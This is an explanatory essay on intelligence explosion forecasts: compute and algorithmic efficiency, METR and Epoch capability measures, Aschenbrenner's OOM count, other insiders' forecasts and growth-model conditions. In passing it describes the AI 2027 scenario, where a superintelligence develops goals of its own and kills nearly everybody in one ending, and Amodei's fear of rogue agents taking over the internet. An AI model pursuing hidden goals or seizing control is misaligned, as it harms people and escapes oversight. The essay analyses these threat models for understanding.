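# The Intelligence Explosion Forecast and the Compounding of Algorithmic Efficiency with Compute

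## What an intelligence explosion is and how AI progress is counted

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones in turn, so that machine ability far surpasses human ability in a short time. The idea dates from the 1960s, and parts of the AI industry now plan around something like it. Several people who work or have worked at leading AI companies expect AI to take over AI research soon, and then to surpass human experts in every field within a year or a few years. In November 2026, the Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that OpenAI describes itself as "making strong progress" toward an AI researcher model by March 2028.

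Their case is mostly about the inputs to AI progress. Gains in computing power and algorithms multiply each other, and better AI should find better algorithms faster. Following the argument requires a few terms and some care about exactly what people are claiming.

### Good's argument

The classic statement of the idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. The abstract describes the first such machine as incorporating "vast artificial neural circuitry", which fits today's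 models fairly well because they are very large artificial neural networks. Good expected the machine by 2000, but none had been built by then.

"Unquestionably" is too strong, because the argument depends on an assumption that the philosopher David Chalmers identified in *The Singularity* (2010). He split the argument into three steps: people build AI about as intelligent as a person, soon afterwards somebody extends it past the most intelligent person, and then it improves its successors until they are as far above the best human as the best human is above a mouse. The last step needs what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

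Machines that design better machines might not cause an intelligence explosion. Chalmers imagined a 10% gain in one generation that yields only 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. These gains compound to a limit about 21% above the starting point, so there is no explosion even though every machine is better than its designer, as Good's argument requires. The outcome therefore depends on how fast the returns shrink, and AI researchers have particular ways of counting the quantities involved.

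### Compute, algorithms and why they multiply

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into AI models. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Companies divide the same pool of chips among training, inference and experiments. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until it performs well. Inference runs the finished model, mostly to serve users. Experiments test research ideas, often by training trial models that are never released. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

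Bigger training runs produce better models fairly predictably. Scaling laws are fitted curves that relate a model's performance to its size, data and training compute. Researchers use them to test an idea on a small model and extrapolate the result to a large one. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner gives this practice some weight in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*.

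The quantities grow so fast that people count them in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, two OOMs a factor of a hundred, and half an OOM a factor of about 3.2.

Algorithms also improve. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance, so a method that gets the same result with half the compute doubles efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues use GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, as a yardstick. By 2026, the training time needed to match its accuracy at predicting the next piece of text had fallen by a factor of 700, or a bit under three OOMs.

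Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a company gets ten times as many chips and finds algorithms that are ten times as efficient, a training run of the same length has 10 × 10 = 100 times the effective compute. The old algorithms would have needed 100 times the original number of chips to match it. Forecasters usually count these gains in orders of magnitude (OOMs). Because OOMs are logarithmic, the gains add instead of multiplying, so one OOM from chips and one from algorithms make two OOMs of effective compute.

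Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows roughly 4.5 times a year and algorithmic efficiency roughly 3 times a year. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 13.5 times a year, or 0.65 + 0.48 = 1.13 orders of magnitude (OOMs). Changes such as step-by-step reasoning and tool use also let a trained model use ability it already has, which Aschenbrenner calls "unhobbling". Forethought adopts an informal estimate from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, that these changes contribute another factor of 3 a year, which brings the total above 30.

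Because algorithmic efficiency multiplies the compute that chips provide, an algorithm ten times as efficient is as good as ten times the chips. Adding chips requires factories, power stations and a great deal of money, while improving algorithms requires ideas and the compute to test them. If AI can supply the ideas, effective compute might keep growing quickly even with a fixed stock of chips. The forecast of an intelligence explosion depends heavily on that possibility.

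Multiplying efficiency by compute has two problems, though. It treats efficiency as one number that holds at every scale, but some improvements, called scale-dependent innovations, help more when a company uses more compute. Cunningham and colleagues report an estimate of algorithmic progress in pretraining (the first and largest phase of training) of 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times at the scale of the leading models. Testing ideas also uses compute, so a company whose compute stopped growing would have a fixed amount for experiments, and its algorithms might improve more slowly. Past algorithmic progress happened while compute was growing fast, so it is hard to tell from the record what either would do alone.

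### Three claims that people run together

"Recursive self-improvement" is the usual name for AI that contributes to building better AI, which then does the same. It is a slippery phrase. A newspaper may mean a system that designs its successor with no human involved. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, written for the research organisation RAND, mean only systems that contribute to their own improvement. By the RAND definition the process is arguably under way; by the newspaper's, no company has disclosed a case. It helps to drop the phrase for a moment and list what somebody might be asserting:

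- AI speeds up AI research.
- The speed-up sustains itself.
- The process ends in systems far beyond human experts.

By late 2026 few people dispute that AI speeds up AI research. Sarma and colleagues note that several leading companies report that AI writes most of their new code, though no disclosed system sets its own research agenda. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company's models were improving roughly twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. The size of the effect is still uncertain. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with much of METR's report but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" (Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

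A speed-up can be large without sustaining itself. If AI tools permanently triple every researcher's output, progress becomes three times as fast, but it slows again if new ideas then get harder to find, as they do in most fields. In a self-sustaining acceleration, AI's own improvement keeps raising the growth rate while human labour, chips and other outside inputs stay constant. In the models of Cunningham and colleagues, this requires a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency to raise the flow of new improvements by more than 1%. When the acceleration comes from better software alone, on a fixed stock of chips, it is called a software intelligence explosion. There are also slower loops through the economy, in which better AI earns more money to spend on chips.

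Automated AI research, meaning AI that does the whole job of AI researchers and engineers without human help, would not guarantee an intelligence explosion, because the automated researchers could still run into harder problems or a shortage of experiment compute. Good skipped this step when he wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Using data available in September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculated that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves but seemed to be strengthening.

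The claim about systems far beyond human experts is also separate, because an acceleration might stop before AI reaches that level. For example, software that already gets 50% of the possible speed out of a chip can only double in speed, however capable the AI that tunes it. The gains might also stay narrow. AI could become excellent at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the answer in minutes, without becoming much better at work that nobody can check quickly. Cunningham and colleagues include this split between "narrow" and "broad" capabilities in their models, in which only narrow capabilities contribute to the feedback loop.

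AI could also pass human experts in every field without a self-sustaining loop, if companies kept buying more chips and hiring more researchers every year. Aschenbrenner thinks the jump to superintelligence would be startling even at the present pace, and that automated research would make it much faster. A person can therefore expect superintelligence but doubt the explosion, or the reverse. Critics such as the philosopher David Thorstad dispute both that intelligence would grow at an accelerating rate and that AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Most of the argument in 2026 is over these two claims.

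Most people who use the phrase "intelligence explosion", like Good, mean a fast climb to far above human level. Some economists reserve it for capabilities that reach infinity in a finite time. This is mathematically possible if each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes two years, the next one year, the next six months and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Physical limits would stop any such process well short of infinity.

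### How researchers score the models

Effective compute measures the inputs to a model. To tell whether progress is accelerating, researchers also need to measure the resulting capabilities, and two such measures recur in this debate.

METR measures AI models by their time horizon. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that predicted chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run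 on around a third, failed in every run on around a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The number measures how difficult a task is, though people often misread it as the time a model can work alone. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human in the comparison is closer to a new hire than to someone who knows the project, and the tasks have self-contained instructions and results that a computer can score. When METR judged agents' work as a whole and not only by automatic checks, performance dropped substantially.

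A model's time horizon means little without its success rate. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, using METR's data in October 2026, puts the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours for 50% success and about 70 minutes for 80%, a tenfold difference.

The measure is also nearing its upper limit. METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January 2026, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more, and by May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Measurements of horizons of months or years would be even less reliable. Most months-long human work involves other people, and METR had no such tasks to test, which is one reason it called speculation about such horizons "fraught".

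The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, covers more ground. A benchmark is a standard test for AI models, and a good one lasts one to three years before the best models score near the top and it stops telling them apart. The research organisation Epoch AI, in its *Overview* of the index, describes how it stitches 41 benchmarks into one scale. The trick comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. Models that took several of the same tests link those tests together, so a 2023 model and a 2026 model get comparable scores even if they share no test. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

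expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. When C equals D, the model should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three together from benchmark results, without using release dates or compute. It then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

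The same gain in points raises scores more on some tests than on others. ARC-AGI and WeirdML are about equally difficult on this scale, at 145.4, but going from 140 to 150 raises a model's expected score from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI and only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. The zero point is arbitrary, so a model at 150 is not "15% more capable" than one at 130. The scale also assumes that one number can represent general ability. Epoch AI justifies this with the correlation between benchmarks, which had a median of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. That is a strong correlation, but a model could still be much better at some things than its score suggests.

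Anthropic has an internal version, AECI. According to *Epoch AI*, a web digest about the organisation, AECI adds many private benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. METR found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have gained AECI points at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Shifting a scale or stretching it evenly leaves the ratio of two rates unchanged, but a nonlinear rescaling changes it. Chalmers pointed out in 2010 that almost any measure of intelligence that explodes can be rescaled, perhaps with a logarithm, into one that does not, so the argument matters only for measures that match what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. Time horizons, for example, have grown exponentially, which looks like a steepening curve in hours and a straight line in doublings. An acceleration in ECI points can therefore occur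 without one in time horizons, and vice versa.

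## The insiders' case for a jump from current models to superintelligence

The best-known version of the forecast, *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), counts orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute rather than using time horizons or the Epoch Capabilities Index. It turns these counts into a forecast of ability by comparing AI models with schoolchildren. Other people at AI companies have since made similar forecasts, usually with fewer calculations.

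Leopold Aschenbrenner entered Columbia University at fifteen and graduated at nineteen, first in his class, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. He worked for the charitable arm of the crypto exchange FTX and joined OpenAI in 2023, on a team that studied how to control AI smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He disputed that account, saying he had shared a largely harmless document with three outside researchers, according to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*. In June he published the essay and launched an investment fund alongside it.

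He wrote that the essay drew only on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip. Anyone can therefore redo most of his count, even though he had recently been an insider.

### Counting from GPT-2 to GPT-4

Aschenbrenner wanted to show that by 2027 AI models could plausibly do the whole job of an AI researcher or engineer. He took two models that clearly differed in ability and added up the effective compute that separated them. Then he estimated whether AI companies would add as much again by the end of 2027. If they did, he expected another gain in ability of about the same size.

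The two models were GPT-2, from 2019, and GPT-4, from 2023. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler because it could string together a few plausible sentences but could barely count to five. He compared GPT-3, from 2020, to an elementary-school pupil because it could do simple arithmetic and write short advertising copy. He compared GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler because it wrote fairly sophisticated code and beat most high-school students on their exams.

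Aschenbrenner used Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, which were about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3, and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. By these estimates, GPT-3 used 75 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 used 27 to 133 times the compute of GPT-3. The total increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was therefore a factor of 2,000 to 10,000, or 3.3 to 4 orders of magnitude. He gave it as 3,000 to 10,000, or 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude, which makes little difference.

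He had less evidence on algorithms, because the leading companies had stopped publishing their methods. He cited research that put the long-run gain in efficiency at about half an OOM a year, first in image recognition and then in language models. Four years at that rate would be 2 OOMs. He allowed for as little as 1, because GPT-3 was mostly a bigger GPT-2 and OpenAI had finished the main phase of GPT-4's training by 2022.

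The table sets out the count in OOMs, with his projection worked out in two ways.

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to end of 2027, at trend | GPT-4 to end of 2027, his range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 3.5–4 | 2 | 2–3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 | 2 | 1–3 |
| Total | 4.5–6 | 4 | 3–6 (best guess about 5) |
| As a multiple | 30,000–1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000–1,000,000 (best guess 100,000) |

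The middle column uses Aschenbrenner's stated trends of half an OOM a year each for compute and efficiency. The total is 4 OOMs, less than the 4.5 to 6 that separated GPT-2 from GPT-4. (Forethought's later estimates of the two rates would give about 4.5.) His best guess was 5 because he thought companies might outspend the trend. He considered 2 more OOMs of compute very likely and 3 plausible, partly because of rumours that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a computing cluster worth more than $100 billion. He wrote that the forecast only required belief in straight lines on a graph, but a second jump as big as the first also required companies to outspend the trend.

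To illustrate his best guess, Aschenbrenner writes that if GPT-4 took three months to train, a leading company in 2027 could train an equally good model in a minute. Three months is about 130,000 minutes, and dividing by the 100,000-fold gain he expects gives 1.3 minutes. At the trend rate, training would take 13 minutes.

### Unhobbling

The count leaves out unhobbling, which Aschenbrenner considered about as important as either of the other two. A freshly trained model only predicts text. Besides using step-by-step reasoning and tools, companies also make it more useful by training it to give answers people prefer and letting it read much longer documents. METR used a set of its own tasks to test successive versions of GPT-4, all built on the same base model. The base model scored 5%, the version OpenAI released scored 20%, and later training and better tools raised that to nearly 40%.

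Aschenbrenner expected more unhobbling to turn chatbots into something like remote colleagues that would learn a company's documents and conversations as a new hire does, operate a computer, and work on a problem for weeks. If a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute (a token is a word or part of one), a 40-hour week of thinking takes 240,000 tokens and several months takes millions. Chatbots in 2024 could use only hundreds of tokens coherently, so he saw room for about 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more thinking on each problem. To convert this into training compute, he borrowed a result from the board game Hex, in which 1.2 OOMs more compute during play made up for 1 OOM less in training. At that ratio, 4 OOMs more thinking equals about 3.3 OOMs of training compute, which he rounded to 3 and compared to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

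A board game is weak evidence for that conversion, and Aschenbrenner said only that the conversion might hold. But he was right that models had room to think for longer. Three months after his essay, OpenAI released its first model trained to reason at length.

Putting this together, he expected that by 2027 models would outperform people with PhDs and be able to do any job a person could do remotely, which he called artificial general intelligence (AGI). He also wrote that the error bars were large and that progress could stall if companies ran out of text to train on. Meta had already trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, and a cleaned-up public copy of much of the internet held about 30 trillion.

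### From one automated researcher to 100 million

The second stage, in the next chapter of Situational Awareness, begins once AI can do an AI researcher's job. A company that has one automated researcher can run as many copies as its chips allow. Aschenbrenner estimated the number from what companies charged for their models in 2024:

- He assumed tens of millions of chips, each costing about $1 an hour. His total requires about 30 million, so $30 million an hour.
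- A dollar bought about 33,000 tokens from GPT-4 Turbo, at $0.03 per thousand. That makes about 1 trillion tokens an hour.
- A person thinking at 100 tokens a minute gets through 6,000 an hour, so a trillion tokens is the thinking of 167 million people. He rounded this up to 200 million.
- Half of the chips go to experiments, which leaves 83 million by the unrounded figures and 100 million by his.

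The result depends directly on every assumption. With 10 million chips, it would be about 28 million researchers. He also assumed that much better models would cost no more per token, because efficiency gains would offset their greater size, and that a token of the model's thought is worth a token of a person's. He wrote that the exact numbers did not matter much, and I think he was right on that narrow point, because an estimate a hundred times too high would still leave 1 million researchers, compared with the few hundred he thought did this work at a leading company.

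He then traded copies for speed. The researcher Jacob Steinhardt had estimated that a company could replace k³ copies of a model with one copy that runs k² times as fast. With k = 5, 125 copies become one that is 25 times as fast. Aschenbrenner started from 100 million copies at five times human speed and arrived at about 1 million at 100 times human speed. But the 100 million figure assumed copies thinking at ordinary human speed. At five times that speed, the same chips would run only about 20 million copies, and the trade would leave about 160,000. This factor-of-five error again does little harm to his argument.

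He assumed that the automated researchers, who would add up to about a million times the present research effort, would make algorithmic progress at least ten times as fast. Progress would then rise from half an OOM a year to 5 OOMs, which is a decade of progress at the old rate. He called the tenfold figure conservative. It implies that each tenfold increase in research effort speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.47, since six such speedups multiply to ten. This is modest by the standard of past hiring, but that may be a poor guide because the chips available for experiments would not grow a million times along with the researchers.

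Aschenbrenner equated those 5 OOMs with the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Most of the OOMs in the earlier jump came from physical compute, and there was also a good deal of unhobbling. The second jump would start from a system as good as the best human researchers, and he expected it to end in superintelligence, probably within a year.

### The bottlenecks and the slower schedule

He conceded several things that could slow this down:

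- Automated researchers would have to share a limited stock of chips for experiments, which he thought was the most important limit.
- People would hold up the work until AI could do all of it, and the last tenth of a researcher's job might be especially hard to automate.
- Algorithms cannot improve forever, because another 25 OOMs would mean training GPT-4 with about ten calculations.
- Ideas get harder to find, so the extra researchers might only keep progress at its present pace.
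- Diminishing returns might also make an initial burst of progress fizzle out.
- Large training runs take months, so a company could fit only a handful into the year.

Aschenbrenner answered each of these objections. He argued that automated researchers could get at least ten times as much out of the same chips by avoiding bugs and choosing experiments better. Colleagues at AI companies told him that these measures alone would save a factor of 3 to 10 in compute on most projects. He also argued that it would be a strange coincidence if a millionfold increase in effort were exactly enough to keep progress steady. He accepted that the bottlenecks ruled out an overnight explosion, and he gave a slower schedule in case full automation takes longer.

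In 2026/27, AI that can nearly replace an engineer would make work 1.5 to 2 times as fast. In 2027/28, AI would automate more than 90% of research, and progress would be at least 3 times as fast. In 2028/29, progress would be at least 10 times as fast, and superintelligence would follow. If the starting pace is half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year, those three years would bring 0.75 to 1 OOM, then 1.5, then 5. That adds up to a bit over 7 OOMs, compared with 1.5 at the starting pace.

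About two-thirds of the total comes in the final year, after AI takes over the last tenth of the work. If people still did a tenth of the work at their old speed and AI did the rest instantly, research could go at most ten times as fast, and less in practice. So the forecast depends heavily on the tasks that are hardest to automate. Aschenbrenner expected automating them to take a few years at most, because another generation of models or some further unhobbling would probably be enough.

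### What other insiders forecast

Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, published the most detailed scenario of this kind, *AI 2027*, in April 2025 with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain month by month. In early 2026, OpenBrain uses AI to do in one week the research that would take 1.5 weeks without it, and by January 2027 it does three weeks' worth of unaided research each week.

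In the AI 2027 scenario, a company called OpenBrain has an AI by March 2027 that codes better than any person. It runs 200,000 copies, which AI 2027 equates to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. That is 1.5 million coders' worth of work, but research goes only about 4 times as fast, because coding is only part of the job and the experiments still need chips. By September a better system has raised the pace to 50 times, and superintelligence arrives around the end of the year. The system turns out to have goals of its own. In one ending OpenBrain races on and AI kills nearly everybody, and in the other the company slows down and people keep control.

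The 50-fold pace forecast in *AI 2027* is much bolder than Aschenbrenner's 10-fold. If it lasted a year, it would bring 25 OOMs, the amount he had called impossible, so it could only be brief. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave 2027 as the most likely year, but their median was somewhat later, which is not clear from the title.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, started from the finished system. His *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, describes AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. The chips that trained it could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asked readers to imagine 50 million of them. One million copies at 50 times human speed would do as much thinking as 50 million people, so his figure is close to Aschenbrenner's.

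Amodei gave a "decent chance" that powerful AI would arrive in one or two years and a very strong chance that it would come in the next few. He reasoned that if AI kept improving as smoothly as it had for a decade, it would be better than people at essentially everything within a few years. AI was also writing much of Anthropic's code, and he thought the company might be one or two years from a model that builds its successor by itself. He added that AI might advance much more slowly than he imagined.

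Aschenbrenner expected the automated researcher to trigger the jump to superintelligence, whereas Amodei's "country of geniuses" is already far more capable than the automated researcher. A LessWrong post, *On the Adolescence of Technology*, objected that such a country would immediately work on AI and improve itself much further. One reply was that an AI robustly smarter than people would see the danger of building something much smarter than itself and might hold off.

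By the autumn, Amodei was asking the industry to slow down. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of badly behaved AI agents could take over much of the internet. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he called a pause infeasible and undesirable, and proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

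Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in late July that developers might need to slow down voluntarily, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development*. At about the same time, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to help pace automated AI development. Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed with Amodei in September, Singh (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*. These statements show that the heads of rival companies took the risk seriously, or wanted to appear to. They add little to the forecast because they contain no dates or probabilities.

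Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, put the chance of AI research with no human involvement at 60% or more by the end of 2028. He meant a system that could plausibly build its own successor. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that he gave about 30% for 2027 and relied mainly on benchmark trends. These figures imply that if such a system does not exist by the end of 2027, the chance of one in 2028 is about 43% (30 points out of the remaining 70).

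Clark's forecast is narrower than Aschenbrenner's. He predicts that AI will automate AI research but leaves open how far the automated researchers will get. He did tell Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that he expected the trend to speed up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is more cautious still, saying that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for.

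### Problems with counting OOMs

Unhobbling has no natural unit. Aschenbrenner cited a study in which human feedback made a small model as popular with raters as one more than 100 times its size, and he wrote that step-by-step reasoning could be worth more than 10 times the compute on maths problems. Multiplying these figures to get 3 OOMs, nearly as much as the growth in compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4, would be meaningless because the first measures which answers people prefer and the second measures maths scores. To his credit, he did not multiply them, and he left unhobbling out of his main graph.

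Defenders can fairly call the count conservative as evidence that models will improve, because it leaves out a large gain from unhobbling. But Aschenbrenner's conclusion was about models that can do a researcher's job, and he relied on unhobbling to get there from a chatbot. The date in his forecast depends most on this gain, which he could not count.

School grades are also a poor scale for models. GPT-2 could barely count to five yet could write a half-coherent paragraph about the Civil War, a combination no preschooler has. GPT-4 beat most high-school students on exams but could not reliably carry out a week-long project, as many of them can. Giving more weight to planning would put GPT-4 several grades lower. The comparison also assumes that 5 OOMs add the same number of grades from any starting point, even above the best human researcher, where there are no grades.

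Aschenbrenner himself called the analogy highly imperfect. He gave GPT-4 the grade of a high-school student in 2023, and he may have recently given the same grade to much better models. According to *Mega-bulish für die Anthropic-Aktie*, a German article about his November 2026 letter to investors, he expects models to go from the level of a high-school student to that of a software developer or legal intern in 2027. The article is a secondhand paraphrase and may misstate the letter, but if it is accurate, the grades are not very precise.

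Aschenbrenner's argument does not depend on them. An intelligence explosion requires AI that is good at AI research, whatever its other abilities, and researchers can test that directly. He thought AI research was fairly straightforward: read papers, think of ideas, run experiments and interpret the results. Some of the biggest advances had been very simple, such as adding a layer's input back to its output. But ideas often look simple after somebody has found them, and the essay gives no evidence about how many bad ideas people had to try first.

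The trend is also based on only three models, which give two intervals with very different growth rates. Compute grew by 1.9 OOMs in the year or so between GPT-2 and GPT-3, and by 1.4 to 2.1 OOMs in the roughly three years between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Aschenbrenner treated the first increase as a one-off, because OpenAI had gone from a small experiment to a whole data centre. That leaves a single interval that looks like his trend of half an OOM a year.

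Aschenbrenner had more data for the individual trends. Epoch AI's compute figures go back about a decade and a half and cover many models. He also pointed out that model performance had followed a predictable curve across more than 15 orders of magnitude of effective compute. This is good evidence that the next model will be better than the last at predicting text, and fairly good evidence that it will score higher on tests. It is much weaker evidence of when a model can replace a researcher, because no earlier model on the curve had done so.

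Aschenbrenner also expected about 10 OOMs of growth in the 2020s and far slower growth after the early 2030s. Companies could raise spending from a million dollars for a model to perhaps a trillion for a cluster, but after that, spending could grow only about as fast as the economy. He was uncertain how many OOMs AGI needs, but because companies were getting through them unusually quickly, he expected AGI this decade if it came soon at all. If the 2020s do not produce an automated researcher, his method predicts a long wait.

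### What insiders know and what they stand to gain

People inside AI companies see models months before the public does, and see how much their colleagues use them. Amodei referred to this early access in January, when he wrote that he had looked at how the next few months of models were shaping up. Outsiders cannot check such a claim, so its reliability depends on the speaker's judgement and honesty. But less of the case rests on private knowledge than one might expect, since Aschenbrenner and Clark both said that they had worked from public information.

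The speakers also have a lot of money at stake. Outlook India noted that when Amodei published his September essay, Anthropic had already submitted draft papers for a stock-market listing and Musk's xAI had recently raised $20 billion. Anthropic's shares began trading in November. Quartz had read Amodei's January essay partly as a positioning statement. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, accused AI companies of stoking fears about cybersecurity in order to sell protection against them, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could 'Outrun Our Ability to Understand and Control'*. Huang also has a financial interest, since Nvidia would lose chip sales in a slowdown.

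It is hard to tell which way these interests push. A forecast of superintelligence in two years makes an AI company look valuable. A warning that its products might be catastrophic could put off customers and invite regulation, but a slowdown that applied to everyone would also protect whichever companies were ahead. The blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, found that interpretations of Amodei's essay ranged from marketing before the listing to a proposal far too weak for the danger.

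Some insiders have quit over their views. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the industry in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He no longer had a product to sell, and his resignation is good evidence that he was sincere. But people who resign in protest tend to be the most worried members of a company and may not represent the rest.

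Aschenbrenner bet on his forecast through a fund that gained 439% in the first half of 2026 and lost 65% in the third quarter. An investment of £100 would have become £539 and then about £189, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter and Still Finished September*. The loss came from falling AI shares and borrowed money, while companies went on building the data centres he had predicted. Neither figure is much evidence about whether automated researchers are close. By November about half of the fund's remaining $10 billion was in Anthropic, which gave him a financial interest in that company's success. He was also telling investors that Anthropic's annualised revenue could reach $420 billion by the end of 2027, or $1.2 trillion with fewer constraints, while analysts expected about $130 billion for the year.

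In a February 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Amodei discussed why Anthropic did not buy more compute if AGI was imminent. Holding back might mean that a company doubts its own forecast, or that it is unsure of the year. A company that buys chips for 2027 but doesn't get the revenue until 2029 could go bankrupt first, so even one that gave a 50% chance to AGI within two years would have good reason to be careful.

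Agreement among insiders is also weaker evidence than the number who agree suggests, because people who expect superintelligence soon are more likely to join an AI company, and once there they talk to each other. Aschenbrenner cited growth modelling by Tom Davidson and Carl Shulman as independent support for his view of the returns to research, but he also thanked Shulman for "formative discussions" at the front of the essay.

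## How the feedback loop works in growth models

The modelling Aschenbrenner cited belongs to growth economics, which studies why technology keeps improving at a fairly steady pace even though ideas get harder to find. Charles Jones proposed a standard equation for this in 1995. Several recent models of an intelligence explosion start from that equation and replace the human researchers with AI. In the simplest version, whether progress speeds up or fades depends on the ratio of two numbers.

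### Three ways that efficiency and compute compound

The claim that algorithms and compute compound can mean three different things. The simplest is that effective compute is the product of algorithmic efficiency and physical compute. This involves no feedback, because a gain in one factor doesn't speed up growth in the other.

Researchers also need compute to run the experiments that find better algorithms, so growth in compute probably caused part of the past growth in algorithmic efficiency. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives one reason why that part might be large. Each time companies moved up to a new scale of computing, researchers could look for algorithms that only work at that scale, where nobody had yet found the easy ideas. This compounding helped produce the trends behind the forecast, but it would be missing from a software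 intelligence explosion, because with a fixed stock of chips there are no new scales to move up to.

Greater algorithmic efficiency, in turn, reduces the compute needed for research. If a new method halves the compute needed to run an AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many researchers. If it halves the compute needed to train a small test model, they can run twice as many experiments. These gains need no new chips, so they could in principle keep producing further gains. Growth models are meant to identify the conditions under which that would happen.

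### The condition for self-sustaining growth

Write A for algorithmic efficiency and E for research effort. Jones's equation for AI research is then:

growth rate of A = δ × E^λ × A^(−β)

Here δ is a constant that sets the units. The exponent λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1 and accounts for researchers partly duplicating one another's work when they work at the same time. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by about 30% unless effort rises to compensate.

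As long as people do the research, effort rises only when companies hire. If the research staff grows at a constant rate, efficiency grows at λ/β times that rate. This ratio is the returns to research, r. It is also the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, C. Each gain in efficiency lets the chips run proportionally more AI researchers, so E = C × A. Substituting this into the equation gives:

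growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

Only A changes on the right-hand side. If λ is larger than β, meaning r is above 1, every gain in efficiency raises the growth rate. If r is below 1, every gain lowers the growth rate. If r is exactly 1, efficiency grows exponentially at a constant rate.

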